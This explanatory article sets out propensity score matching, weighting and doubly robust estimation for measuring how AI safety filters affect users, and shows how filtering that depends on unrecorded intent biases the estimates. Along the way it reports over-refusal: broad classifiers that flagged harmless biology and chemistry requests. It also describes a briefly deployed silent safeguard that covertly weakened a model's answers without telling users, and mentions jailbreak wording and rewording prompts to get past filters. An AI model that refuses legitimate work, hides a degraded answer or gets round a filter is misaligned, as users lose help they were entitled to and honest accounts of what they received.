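# Propensity score matching for estimating how AI safety filters affect users, and its failure when filtering depends on unrecorded intent

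## What does it mean to ask how a safety filter affects users?

A safety filter is a mechanism that refuses a request to an AI model, blocks it, or sends it to a weaker model because the request looks risky. Companies that run these filters or build products on filtered models want to know how the filters affect users. They usually use chat logs to compare users whose requests the filter stopped with users whose requests it let through. Those two groups differ in many ways besides the filter. Propensity score matching is a statistical method for removing such differences. The analyst uses the log to estimate each user's probability of being filtered, then compares filtered and unfiltered users whose probabilities are about equal. The method works only if the log records everything that affects both the filtering and the outcome. That condition can fail when a filter reacts to what people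 intend to do with an answer, because logs rarely record intent.

Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one), the company's next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously and expected them to flag some harmless requests. They were especially broad in biology and chemistry, where most requests went to the weaker model, though Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a later update that cut false positives.

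Users received different responses depending on the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes an automatic switch to Opus in the company's own web, desktop and mobile apps. Customers who called the model through the API, the interface that connects other companies' software to it, got a blocked request and a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback themselves. A chemistry student might therefore get a slightly weaker answer in one app and no answer in another. The difference can be large. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Anyone asking about "the effect of the filter" therefore has to specify which of these responses they mean.

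### Choosing an outcome

The operator also has to specify which outcome they mean. A filter could affect whether users come back, whether they rephrase the request and try again or leave for another product, whether those with a legitimate task finish it, and whether those with a harmful plan do less harm. A chat log records returns and rephrased requests fairly well, but it cannot distinguish a user who went to a competitor from one who lost interest. It records almost nothing about harm, which would happen elsewhere, even though preventing harm is the reason for having the filter.

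Even the outcomes in the log are hard to interpret. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied refusals in public logs from 15 chat models, using whether a user wrote again after the model's first reply as the outcome. In one deployment of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. A team concerned with retention would count those messages as engagement, while a team concerned with misuse would count them as attempts to get around the filter.

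### The effect, and why the raw difference is something else

Let T = 1 for a user who encountered the filter and T = 0 for one who did not. Let Y be the chosen outcome, such as 1 if the user returns within a week and 0 otherwise. Let X be the recorded covariates, meaning what the analyst knows about the user or the request from before the filter acted, such as topic, language or past activity.

Each user has two potential outcomes, one being what that user would do after meeting the filter and the other what the same user would do without it:

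Y(1) and Y(0)

For each user, the log records only one of the two outcomes, Y(1) if the user was filtered and Y(0) if not. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial for medical statisticians, lists two conditions for treating the recorded outcome as a potential outcome. One person's treatment must not change another person's outcome (no interference), and each person's recorded outcome must be the one that would have followed from setting their treatment to the level they received (consistency). Some treatments have several versions. For example, a user who meets Fable's filter may get a refusal or a switch to Opus. The estimate then averages over whatever mix of versions the data contain.

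Nobody can observe the effect on a single user, so analysts settle for averages. The effect on the filtered is the average difference that the filter made to the users who met it:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) suits this problem better than an average over all users, because most users never send anything that a filter would stop. An operator considering loosening the filter wants to know how it affects the people it now catches.

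Half of this quantity is in the log: the average of Y(1) among filtered users is just their average outcome. The other half, E[Y(0) | T = 1], is what those same users would have done with no filter, and no log contains it. The tempting move is to plug in the average outcome of the unfiltered users. Adding and subtracting the missing term shows what that does:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = ATT + { E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] }

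The raw difference on the left equals the effect plus the term in braces, which is the gap that would have separated the two groups with the filter switched off. Confounding means that some common cause, such as the kind of request, influences both who meets the filter and what users go on to do, so that in general this gap is not zero:

E[Y(0) | T = 1] ≠ E[Y(0) | T = 0]

The gap can be most of what the analyst sees. For one of Kireyev's models, Koala-13b, users wrote again 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer. Once Kireyev adjusted for the text of the prompt and a score of how risky it was, 3 points remained. If that adjustment is right, about 18 of the 21 points had nothing to do with being refused. Kireyev's explanation is that refusals concentrate on risky prompts, and people who send those tend to stop early whatever the reply. (The interval around the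 adjusted figure runs from −6.4 to +0.2, so it is compatible with no effect at all.)

The same problem arises when the outcome is whether a task gets finished. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long multi-step jobs, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the filter brought in Opus 4.8. We can't treat this 5-point gap as the filter's effect on the pass rate, because the two figures come from different tasks and the testers could not see how Fable would have done alone on the second group.

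To recover the missing half from the log, an analyst needs two further assumptions. Unconfoundedness holds if, among users with the same recorded covariates, meeting the filter is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X

Overlap holds if users with any given covariates have some chance of meeting the filter and some chance of not meeting it:

0 < P(T = 1 | X) < 1

With both in hand, unfiltered users can stand in for filtered ones who share their covariates:

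E[Y(0) | T = 1] = E{ E[Y | T = 0, X] | T = 1 }

In words: for each filtered user, take the average outcome of the unfiltered users with the same X, and then average those figures over all the filtered users. (For the effect on the filtered, slightly less would do. Only Y(0) has to be unrelated to the filtering, and only the upper limit on the probability matters.)

Overlap is easier to check than unconfoundedness. An analyst can look for failures of overlap in the data, and with a broad filter will often find them. For example, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, Vals AI reported, which leaves almost no unfiltered cases on those topics for comparison. Unconfoundedness is a claim about what filtered users would have done without the filter, which the log does not record. If X omits a variable that affects both filtering and the outcome, the formula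 above still produces an estimate, and the analyst cannot detect the error from the estimate alone.

### Request, session or user

"Met the filter" also has to be defined per request, per session or per user. Fable's classifiers ran on every request, Anthropic's 5% figure counts sessions, and an operator worried about cancellations cares about users. The choice changes who ends up in the filtered group. Suppose, for illustration, that every session had the same 5% chance of triggering the filter, independently of the others. A user with twenty sessions would have a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of meeting the filter at least once, compared with 5% for a user with one session. A comparison of users therefore puts more heavy users in the filtered group. Because heavy users are more likely to return anyway, the filter could appear to make people more loyal.

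Counting by request avoids this problem, but one flag affects everything after it. In the apps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memory, according to the same page, so the trigger may be something the user never wrote. On the API, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing", which sends later requests in that conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour after a fallback if the developer has fallbacks enabled. No classifier declined those later requests, so they lack the block that normally marks a handoff between models. An analyst who counts handoff blocks will count them as unfiltered even though the weaker model wrote the answers. The usage record in each response does show which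 model ran. Kireyev avoids the problem by treating each conversation as one unit and looking only at whether the first reply was a refusal.

Some filters act on whole accounts or companies. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* page says that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can limit the revocation to one person. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. An employee who never asked about hacking can then lose access because of a colleague's activity, which violates the no-interference assumption. An OpenAI help page adds that a person's recent activity in Codex, the company's coding tool, may affect their requests in ChatGPT. Someone with only the ChatGPT log would see the effect on those requests but not the Codex activity that caused it.

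All of this assumes that the analyst can tell which users met the filter. At launch, Fable 5 also had a silent safeguard for requests to help develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that the model still responded to these requests, but with interventions that limited its effectiveness, and that users were not notified. Anthropic estimated that this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original text, which said these cases were in fewer than 0.1% of organisations and listed methods such as rewriting the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic abandoned the silent version within 48 hours. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation for making the safeguard silent, which was that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and produce very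 few false positives.

A customer's log from those two days would show an ordinary answer from the ordinary model, so the analysis would count the user as unfiltered (T = 0). If such users behave like other filtered users, including them in the comparison group biases the estimated effect toward zero. This bias would be trivial across all traffic, but it might not be within one of the few affected organisations.

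Visible interventions can also go unnoticed. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a normal, successful response, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus in a separate log event rather than in the answer, and outside testers had to search for it. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that routed sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model, with even less to show users that a switch had happened. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notification.

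### Why operators seldom run the experiment

A randomised test would remove the confounding. If users are assigned to the filter at random, T is independent of Y(0) and Y(1), the term in braces is zero on average, and the raw difference is the effect. But to measure the effect on filtered users, a provider must answer a random share of the requests its policy would refuse. Kireyev points out that this is an ethical burden, and that it falls on exactly the cases that are informative. For example, no provider wants to give working malware to half the people who request it in order to measure its effect on whether they return.

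The reverse experiment, refusing a random share of harmless requests, is safer, but it measures the effect on people the filter does not normally stop rather than on those it does. A test limited to false alarms would be easier to defend, but a provider that could reliably identify false alarms would have little reason to keep blocking them.

Firms that buy access to a model cannot switch off its core filter to run an experiment. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* states that the built-in protections of its Gemini models are always active and that customers cannot modify them. Google does offer a second layer of filters that customers can configure, and a developer on Anthropic's API can decide whether a refused request goes on to another model. A buyer could randomise either of those, but it would learn only about the optional layer or about what should follow a refusal,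 not about the core filter. Moving half of its users to another provider would not help much either, because, as Kireyev notes, capability, style, speed and cost all change along with the refusals. A firm also cannot run an experiment now on a model it stopped using in 2023.

Kireyev still prefers an experiment, where one is possible, for measuring effects across a whole population. Operators who can't run one face a problem familiar to medical researchers. Goetghebeur and colleagues observe that people often have to make treatment decisions without trial evidence, while patient registries accumulate data on more people and more variables than any trial could. Chat logs are similarly plentiful, so matching is a natural method to try. For each filtered user, the analyst looks for an unfiltered user with the same topic, language, account age and history, and uses that person's outcome in place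 of the missing Y(0). This is easy with three or four coarse covariates, but with thirty, hardly any two users agree on all of them, and the analyst needs a way to decide which differences to ignore.

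## How does propensity score matching build a comparison group?

Even six covariates can be too many for exact matching. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, cites a 1947 study that began with 671 treated people and 523 untreated ones and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical variables. Propensity score matching requires agreement on only one number, the propensity score:

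e(X) = P(T = 1 | X)

Two users with a score of 0.3 may have little else in common. One might have asked about network scanning from a five-year-old account, and the other about fertiliser from an account opened that morning. They are a poor match as individuals, but the argument for pairing them is about whole groups of users and rests on two results from 1983.

### Why one number can stand in for many

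Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that the score balances the covariates. Among users with the same score, X has the same distribution in the filtered group as in the unfiltered group:

T ⊥ X | e(X)

The proof takes two lines. The score is computed from X, so an analyst who already knows X learns nothing more from the score:

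P(T = 1 | X, e(X)) = P(T = 1 | X) = e(X)

An analyst who knows only the score has to average over all the values of X that share it:

P(T = 1 | e(X)) = E[ P(T = 1 | X) | e(X) ] = E[ e(X) | e(X) ] = e(X)

The two probabilities are equal, so once the score is known, X doesn't help further in predicting who met the filter. In other words, X is balanced at that score. For example, among all users with a score of 0.3, people asking about network scanning make up the same share of both groups. The mismatches within pairs run in both directions and cancel out.

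Neither Y(0) nor Y(1) appears in this proof. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that the balancing property concerns only the treatment and the covariates and does not require unconfoundedness. The property therefore holds for any log, even one that omits all the important variables.

The other result does need the assumption. If unconfoundedness holds given X, it also holds given the score alone:

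{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | X implies {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ T | e(X)

To prove it, start with the probability of being filtered for users whose potential outcomes and score are known, and average over X:

P(T = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), e(X)) = E[ P(T = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), X) | Y(0), Y(1), e(X) ]

Unconfoundedness means that the potential outcomes add nothing to X in predicting T, so we can drop them from the inner probability. That leaves P(T = 1 | X), which is e(X), and the average of e(X) among users with the same e(X) is e(X). Given the score, the probability of being filtered therefore doesn't depend on the potential outcomes. Overlap also holds when we group users by score, because the score is strictly between 0 and 1 for every X.

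The step that removes the potential outcomes from the inner probability relies on the assumption. If the filter responds to something outside X that also affects what users do next, that step fails, and no function of X can fix it. When they set up the problem, Rosenbaum and Rubin noted that the recorded covariates "may not include all covariates used to make treatment assignments". Forty years later, in *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (2023) described the propensity score as the one crucial observed covariate and paired it with one crucial unobserved covariate. The two are equal when unconfoundedness holds. They call controlling for observed covariates a prelude to the step from association to causation.

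With both assumptions in place, the missing half of the effect on the filtered needs only the score:

E[Y(0) | T = 1] = E{ E[Y | T = 0, e(X)] | T = 1 }

### From a log to two matched groups

In an invented log of 10,000 users, half asked about ordinary topics and half about security. Topic is the only recorded covariate, and the outcome is whether the user returned the next week.

| Topic | Score | Filtered users who returned | Unfiltered users who returned | Difference (points) |
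|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.11 | 225 of 550 (40.9%) | 2,920 of 4,450 (65.6%) | −24.7 |
| Security | 0.61 | 965 of 3,050 (31.6%) | 930 of 1,950 (47.7%) | −16.1 |
| All | | 1,190 of 3,600 (33.1%) | 3,850 of 6,400 (60.2%) | −27.1 |

The raw difference between filtered and unfiltered users is −27.1 percentage points. But 85% of the filtered users asked about security, compared with 30% of the unfiltered, and people who ask about security return less often whether or not they are filtered. Matching is meant to remove the part of the difference caused by this imbalance.

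**Choosing covariates.** Every covariate has to describe the user or conversation before the filter acted. Suppose a user sends five more messages because the filter stopped the first one. If the analyst matches on conversation length, this user's match will be someone who wrote six messages for other reasons, and the comparison will miss part of the filter's effect. Stuart advises leaving out any variable that the treatment may have affected. For chat logs, this excludes session length, the total number of messages and any rating the user gave afterwards.

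Unfiltered users never had a filter event, so "before" has no obvious meaning for them. Stuart's review explicitly excludes studies whose comparison group has no treatment date. The analyst has to choose a date, for example by taking each user's first request in a given week and using only what the log held up to and including that request.

Within those limits, Stuart recommends including many variables, because leaving out a confounder usually does more harm than including an irrelevant variable. Studies that adjusted only for convenient variables, such as demographics, have generally performed poorly. But a variable that nearly determines treatment can eliminate overlap. If the operator stores the classifier's risk score, and the filter stops every request above a cutoff, a model that includes the score will give every user a probability of 0 or 1. Leaving the score out makes the overlap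 look fine, but by Stuart's criterion that is acceptable only if the score has no association with the outcome and unconfoundedness holds without it.

**Fitting the score.** Most analysts use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of being filtered, or logit, as a weighted sum of the covariates:

log[ e(X) / (1 − e(X)) ] = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

Calculating the propensity score in the invented log doesn't require a model, because the score is the share of users filtered in each topic: 550/5,000 = 0.11 and 3,050/5,000 = 0.61.

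The goal of a propensity score is to balance the users who met the filter with those who did not. A model that separated the two groups perfectly would leave nobody to match. Austin (2011), in *An Introduction to Propensity Score Methods for Reducing the Effects of Confounding*, advises against judging a score by how well it predicts treatment, because the usual measure of how well a model separates treated from untreated people does not show whether the model is correctly specified.

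Newer evidence complicates this advice somewhat. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, used a case in which Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random subset of devices while other users could turn it on themselves. They could therefore compare each method's estimate from the opt-in data with the experimental result. For a general measure of device performance, models that predicted better on held-out data led to estimates closer to the experiment, and the worst-fitting models did no better than the raw difference between adopters and non-adopters. Those estimates also relied on a model of the outcome, so they do not directly test Austin's advice about the score. Even the best score model predicted adoption weakly, with an AUC (the probability that it ranks a random adopter above a random non-adopter) just under 0.6,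 where 0.5 is guessing.

The simplest algorithm takes the filtered users one at a time and matches each to the unfiltered user with the closest propensity score. Matching without replacement uses each unfiltered user at most once, while matching with replacement can pair the same unfiltered user with several filtered users.

Whether to match with replacement matters when filtered users outnumber the unfiltered users who resemble them. The invented log has 3,050 filtered security users and 1,950 unfiltered ones. Without replacement, 1,100 filtered security users are left over, and the algorithm pairs them with people who asked about ordinary topics. The comparison group is then 54% security users rather than 85%, and the estimate is −22.9 points. Rosenbaum and Rubin reported simulations of the same shortage. When the two groups started one standard deviation apart, matching 50 treated units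 from a pool of 100 controls removed 67% of the bias due to recorded covariates, and matching from a pool of 200 removed 90%.

**Setting a caliper.** A caliper is the largest difference in score that the analyst will accept within a pair. A common choice is 0.2 standard deviations of the score's logit. According to Austin, this removes about 99% of the bias from measured confounders if the logit has the same variance in both groups. In the invented log, the two topics differ by about 2.5 in logit and the caliper is about 0.25, so both members of a pair must come from the same topic.

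Matching with the caliper and without replacement discards the 1,100 filtered users left without a match. The matched groups have exactly the same mix of topics, and the estimate averages −18.0. But this estimate describes only the 2,500 filtered users who were matched, 78% of whom asked about security, compared with 85% of the original 3,600.

Matching also leaves out some treated people in real studies. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, matched heart-attack patients who left hospital with a prescription for statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients who left without one. He found matches for 2,430 of the 3,049 treated patients. High blood lipids, an obvious reason to prescribe a statin, were on record for 57.8% of the treated patients before matching and 47.0% after it. The matched result therefore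 describes a treated group in which fewer patients had the condition the drug is meant to treat. An operator who wants the effect on everyone the filter catches has the same reason to count the filtered users who go unmatched and examine their characteristics.

Matching with replacement avoids the loss in the invented log. All 3,600 filtered users are matched to someone with exactly their score, and each unfiltered security user is used about 1.6 times on average. The estimate is less precise because the comparison relies more heavily on fewer people. Stuart recommends monitoring how often each one is used.

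**Checking balance.** The usual check is the standardised mean difference, which for a covariate with means x̄₁ and x̄₀ and variances s₁² and s₀² in the filtered and unfiltered groups is

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

For a yes-or-no covariate such as topic, the means are proportions p and the variances are p(1 − p). Matching with replacement reduces d for topic from 1.31 to 0. In the statin study, the largest difference among the 24 recorded covariates fell from 0.910 to 0.030. Many researchers treat anything below 0.1 as negligible. Austin notes that there is no consensus on the threshold and that it should probably be stricter for covariates that strongly predict the outcome.

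Significance tests are a poor way to check balance. Matching discards people, and a smaller sample makes any given difference less statistically significant, so balance can seem to improve when only the sample size has changed. Equal means don't guarantee balance either, because two groups can have the same average account age while one consists of middle-aged accounts and the other of very old and very new ones. Analysts therefore also compare variances, whole distributions and combinations of covariates. Plots of the propensity scores help analysts judge overlap, but *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* (Ali, Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues, 2019) warns against using them to measure balance.

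These checks get their force from the balancing property, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) observes. The true score must balance X, so a large imbalance after close matching suggests that the fitted score is wrong. The analyst then adds a squared term or an interaction, matches again and rechecks, all without looking at the outcome. Otherwise it would be easy to keep rematching until the filter looked harmless. (Critics also argue that matching on the score can worsen balance on recorded covariates, which is a separate problem from hidden ones.)

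*Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) describes 0.1 as the common threshold for these checks, but cautions that passing them does not guarantee valid design-based inference, which treats the matched data as though chance had decided who received the treatment.

**Estimating the effect.** Only now does the analyst compare outcomes. With replacement, the 550 filtered users on ordinary topics get partners who return at a rate of 65.6%, and the 3,050 on security topics get partners who return at 47.7%. On average that makes 361 + 1,455 = 1,816 returning partners out of 3,600, or 50.4%. The filtered users returned at 33.1%, and before rounding the difference is

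33.06 − 50.43 ≈ −17.4 percentage points

The same figure comes from weighting the two topic differences by the number of filtered users in each:

(550/3,600) × (−24.7) + (3,050/3,600) × (−16.1) ≈ −17.4

Adjusting for topic removed 9.7 of the original 27.1 points. If we average over all the unfiltered users in each topic instead of matching each filtered user with one of them, a conventional 95% interval is about −19.8 to −14.9.

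### Why a lottery would be different

This output doesn't show whether −17.4 is right. Topic would be perfectly balanced whether or not unconfoundedness held, because the balancing property doesn't depend on it. The interval measures how much the estimate would move with another sample of 10,000 users from the same population. It doesn't account for the possibility that the unfiltered users are a poor stand-in for the filtered ones. To get −17.4, we have to assume that the filtered security users would have returned at 47.7% had the filter let them through. They might instead have returned at 40% or 55% with no change in the log, since these users also differ in what they intend to do with the answers, which the log doesn't record.

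If the operator had instead stopped users at random, 11% of those on ordinary topics and 61% of those on security topics, the log could contain the same numbers as the table above. The analyst would compute the same scores, the same perfect balance and the same −17.4, but the estimate would be sound, apart from sampling error. The only difference is how users came to be stopped, which the table doesn't show.

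Rosenbaum and Rubin point out that in a randomised trial, unlike in an observational study, the propensity score is known in advance (0.5 for everyone if a fair coin decides the assignment), and X is known to include every covariate that both influenced the assignment and might be related to the outcome. A flexible enough model and a large enough log can largely make up for having to estimate the score, but no amount of modelling can make up for a variable missing from X.

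A lottery also balances variables that nobody recorded, but only on average, so any single trial will have some chance differences. By a formula that Austin gives for continuous covariates, the standardised difference in a trial with n people per group has a standard deviation of √(2/n), whether or not the covariate was recorded. That is about 0.14 with 100 people per group and 0.02 with 3,600. A difference that the filter creates does not shrink as the sample grows, so collecting ten times as many logs would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

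Matching can balance recorded variables better than random assignment. Rosenbaum and Rubin compared 590 heart patients who had bypass surgery with 925 who received drugs, sorting them into five groups by propensity score. Within the groups, the 74 covariates were better balanced than would be expected under random assignment. This result doesn't directly show whether covariates the hospital didn't record were also balanced.

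Stuart notes that controlling for recorded covariates also controls for unrecorded ones to the extent that the two are correlated, and for that reason considers unconfoundedness often more reasonable than it first sounds. This is a fair point for a rich medical record. In a log that records only the topic, matching removes only the part of the unrecorded difference between groups that topic predicts, and the rest stays in the estimate.

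### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Matching is only one way to use the score. Weighting keeps every user and changes how much each one counts. To estimate the effect on the filtered, each filtered user gets a weight of 1 and each unfiltered user gets the odds of being filtered:

w = e(X) / (1 − e(X))

In the invented log, the weight e(X)/(1 − e(X)) for unfiltered users is 0.11/0.89 ≈ 0.124 on ordinary topics and 0.61/0.39 ≈ 1.564 on security topics. The 4,450 unfiltered users on ordinary topics then count as 550 and the 1,950 on security topics count as 3,050, the same mix as in the filtered group, and the estimate is again −17.4. Weighting filtered users by 1/e(X) and unfiltered users by 1/(1 − e(X)) instead gives the average effect over all 10,000 users. That estimate is −20.4, because ordinary topics, where the measured drop is larger, now count for half the total. Weighting is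 sensitive to extreme scores because, with the first set of weights, an unfiltered user with a score of 0.99 would count as 99 people, and a small error in the fitted score can change the estimate a lot.

Doubly robust estimation adds a model of the outcome. Let m(X) be the predicted return rate of an unfiltered user with covariates X, and let n₁ be the number of filtered users. The estimate is

ATT = (1/n₁) { Σ over filtered users of [Y − m(X)] − Σ over unfiltered users of w × [Y − m(X)] }

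The first sum compares filtered users' actual outcomes with their predicted ones. The second measures the average prediction error among unfiltered users, reweighted to resemble the filtered group, and subtracting it from the first removes that error. If the analyst predicts a 60.2% return rate for everyone, ignoring topic, the first sum is −27.1 points, the raw difference. The reweighted unfiltered users return at 50.4%, so the predictions are 9.7 points too high, and the correction brings the estimate to −17.4 points. The method is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it needs only the outcome model or the propensity score model to be right, not both.

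The protection covers mistakes in how X enters the models, but not variables missing from X. An outcome model can perfectly predict how unfiltered security users behave and still be wrong about how the filtered ones would have behaved without the filter. Goetghebeur and colleagues group outcome regression with the propensity score methods because all of them assume no unmeasured confounding.

Young and Dillon applied five methods to real data from devices whose owners chose the Windows feature themselves: linear regression, a more flexible outcome model, matching, weighting and doubly robust estimation. All five produced 95% intervals that contained the experimental result for the general performance measure, but none did for the outcome the feature was designed to change. Even the best methods estimated a 54% decline in that outcome, compared with 43% in the experiment, and the adjusted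 estimates were barely distinguishable from the raw difference. These are average effects over a trimmed sample, not effects on adopters alone. Young and Dillon suspect that one or more unobserved confounders are responsible for the errors.

The agreement among the five methods was therefore no evidence that any of them was right. The devices and recorded covariates were the same for both outcomes, so analysts have to defend unconfoundedness separately for each one. An analyst with good grounds for trusting a matched estimate of how often filtered users rephrase a request can't assume that the same grounds support an estimate of whether those users come back.

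## How can a filter depend on intent that the logs do not record?

Unrecorded intent does not always bias a matched comparison. Suppose a filter reads only the prompt, and the log stores the full prompt. Two hundred people send exactly the same request for a script that scans a network for open ports. Sixty plan to break into a network and 140 administer one. The filter can't distinguish them, so if it stops half of the requests at random, it will stop about 30 of the 60 intruders and 70 of the 140 administrators. Intruders then make up about 30% of both the filtered and unfiltered groups. They may be much more or less likely than administrators to come back, but this affects the filtered and unfiltered groups equally.

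A causal graph shows why this works. In such a graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Intent (U) affects the prompt (X), because people write what they think will get them what they want. The prompt affects whether the filter acts (T), and the filter affects the outcome (Y). Intent also affects the outcome directly, and the prompt may too:

U → X → T → Y, with U → Y and X → Y

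The graph has no arrow directly from U to T. A back-door path is a path between T and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into T. This graph has two, T ← X → Y and T ← X ← U → Y, and both can make filtered and unfiltered users differ for reasons other than the filter.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proved that adjusting for a set of recorded variables is enough if the set contains no effects of the treatment and blocks every back-door path. This is the back-door criterion. Conditioning on a variable normally blocks any path that runs through it. The exception is a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, which blocks the path until it is conditioned on. The prompt comes before the filter and is not a collider on either back-door path, so matching on the prompt satisfies the criterion. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course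 in Good and Bad Control*, include this kind of case among their "good controls" because a recorded variable can block the path from an unobserved confounder even if it is not itself a common cause of treatment and outcome.

In symbols, intent is harmless when

P(T = 1 | X, U) = P(T = 1 | X)

Intent can still predict filtering across the whole log, since people with harmful plans may write riskier prompts. The equation requires only that intent not help predict filtering once the prompt is known. In practice, filters often use information beyond the prompt, and analysts often match on only part of what the prompt contains.

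### Signals from outside the prompt

Anthropic is factoring in "a range of account trust signals", among other factors, so that its safeguards block fewer legitimate requests, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Opus 5 models. The page does not list the signals. OpenAI says that if an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, it may temporarily run additional checks on every request from that account to certain models, including requests on unrelated subjects. Further risky activity can extend the period.

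OpenAI vets security professionals through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and its classifiers refuse fewer requests from approved professionals for work such as malware analysis. According to OpenAI, an approved person who signs in to Codex through ChatGPT must also turn on a setting called Daybreak before making the request, or the standard refusals apply. The same person could therefore send the same prompt twice and get different treatment, depending on whether they had expected to need the setting.

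These signals add a variable A, for account information, to the graph. What people intend to do shapes their account's history and the permissions they apply for, and the filter reacts to both. This creates a back-door path that the prompt does not block:

T ← A ← U → Y

Suppose the filter in the opening example also uses account history. It still stops 100 of the 200 identical requests, but the stopped requests now come from 45 of the 60 intruders and 55 of the 140 administrators. Intruders make up 45% of the filtered group and 15% of the unfiltered group. Every balance check on the prompt will still pass, because both requests in each matched pair have the same prompt.

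Account history causes this problem if it is related to both filtering and the outcome, even if it doesn't reveal intent accurately. For example, a student with a week of virology coursework and someone planning an attack could build up similar records. A provider that stores A as it stood before the request can include it in X. A company that buys access to the model may see only its own users' conversations, in which case it cannot match on the provider's signals.

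### Wording that the analyst's summary leaves out

Few prompts are identical, so analysts can't match on the full text even when the log records it. They match on a summary instead, such as a topic code or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning). The summary has to keep everything in the wording that affects both the filter and the outcome.

Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, faced this problem in a study of censorship in China. They compared users of the social media site Weibo whose posts censors had removed with users whose similar posts had stayed up. In their example, two posts pay equal attention to large public marches, but one describes a political protest and the other a holiday parade. Censors are more likely to remove the post about the protest, but a summary based on topics alone could treat the two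 as equivalent.

Safety filters also distinguish between requests on the same topic. Anthropic says that Opus 5 may hand over requests to a weaker model if they involve exploit generation, penetration testing or scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities, but that users can still ask Opus 5 to scan source code for them. All of these requests would have the topic code "security" in the invented log of 10,000 users, so the 3,050 filtered security users and the 1,950 unfiltered ones might have asked for quite different things despite being perfectly matched in the log.

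Embeddings keep more detail, but they also lose some. In a matched pair that Kireyev gives from the model Vicuna-13b, one prompt asked for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours, and the other for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house. Their embeddings had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical direction, but the model refused the first prompt and answered the second. This difference may reveal little about the two users, because both prompts fill in the same template. Kireyev also raises the more serious possibility that the embedding misses jailbreak wording, which is designed to get around a model's refusals, while the model reacts to it. A person who uses such wording probably expects a refusal and may be prepared to keep trying.

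A good summary of the text can still remove much of the bias. Roberts and colleagues tested theirs on 3,201 articles about international relations. They simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether an article used quantitative methods, then left that variable out of the matching. The true effect was −0.2. On average, the estimate was off by 0.113 without matching, by 0.034 after matching on topics alone, and by 0.022 after matching on topics plus a word-based measure of how likely an article was to be treated. The last method removed about 80% of the bias, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 83% of the simulations. Inferring intent from a prompt is harder, because an article's method affects its vocabulary over many pages, while a one-line request for a port scanner may contain no trace of what the user plans to do with it.

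### Prompts rewritten after an earlier block

After a filter blocks a prompt, users often reword it, sometimes on the provider's advice. Anthropic says editing the previous message before retrying often helps, because the original request can trigger the safeguards again if it remains in the conversation. OpenAI suggests retrying an allowed request with a narrower scope. Any prompt written after a block may therefore be partly an effect of the filter, and the back-door criterion rules out matching on variables that the treatment affects.

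*Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) gives this problem a name. Treatment leakage occurs when the treatment affects the text that the analyst uses for adjustment, so that the text W still depends on T after accounting for the confounder U:

W is not independent of T given U

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked phone, is blocked by the filter, and tries again with "how do I get into my own locked phone?" Another person types the second version first and gets an answer. If the analyst matches users on their latest prompt, these two people look identical. But the first chose that wording because of the block, while the second was describing their situation. Among people who wrote the milder version, those who had been blocked are therefore more likely to have wanted something other than access to their own phone.

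In the graph, the rewritten prompt is a collider. Both the earlier block and the user's intent affect it, so conditioning on it opens the path

T → X ← U → Y

Cinelli and colleagues call a variable in this position a bad control. Matching on it can create bias even if the filter stopped the first request at random.

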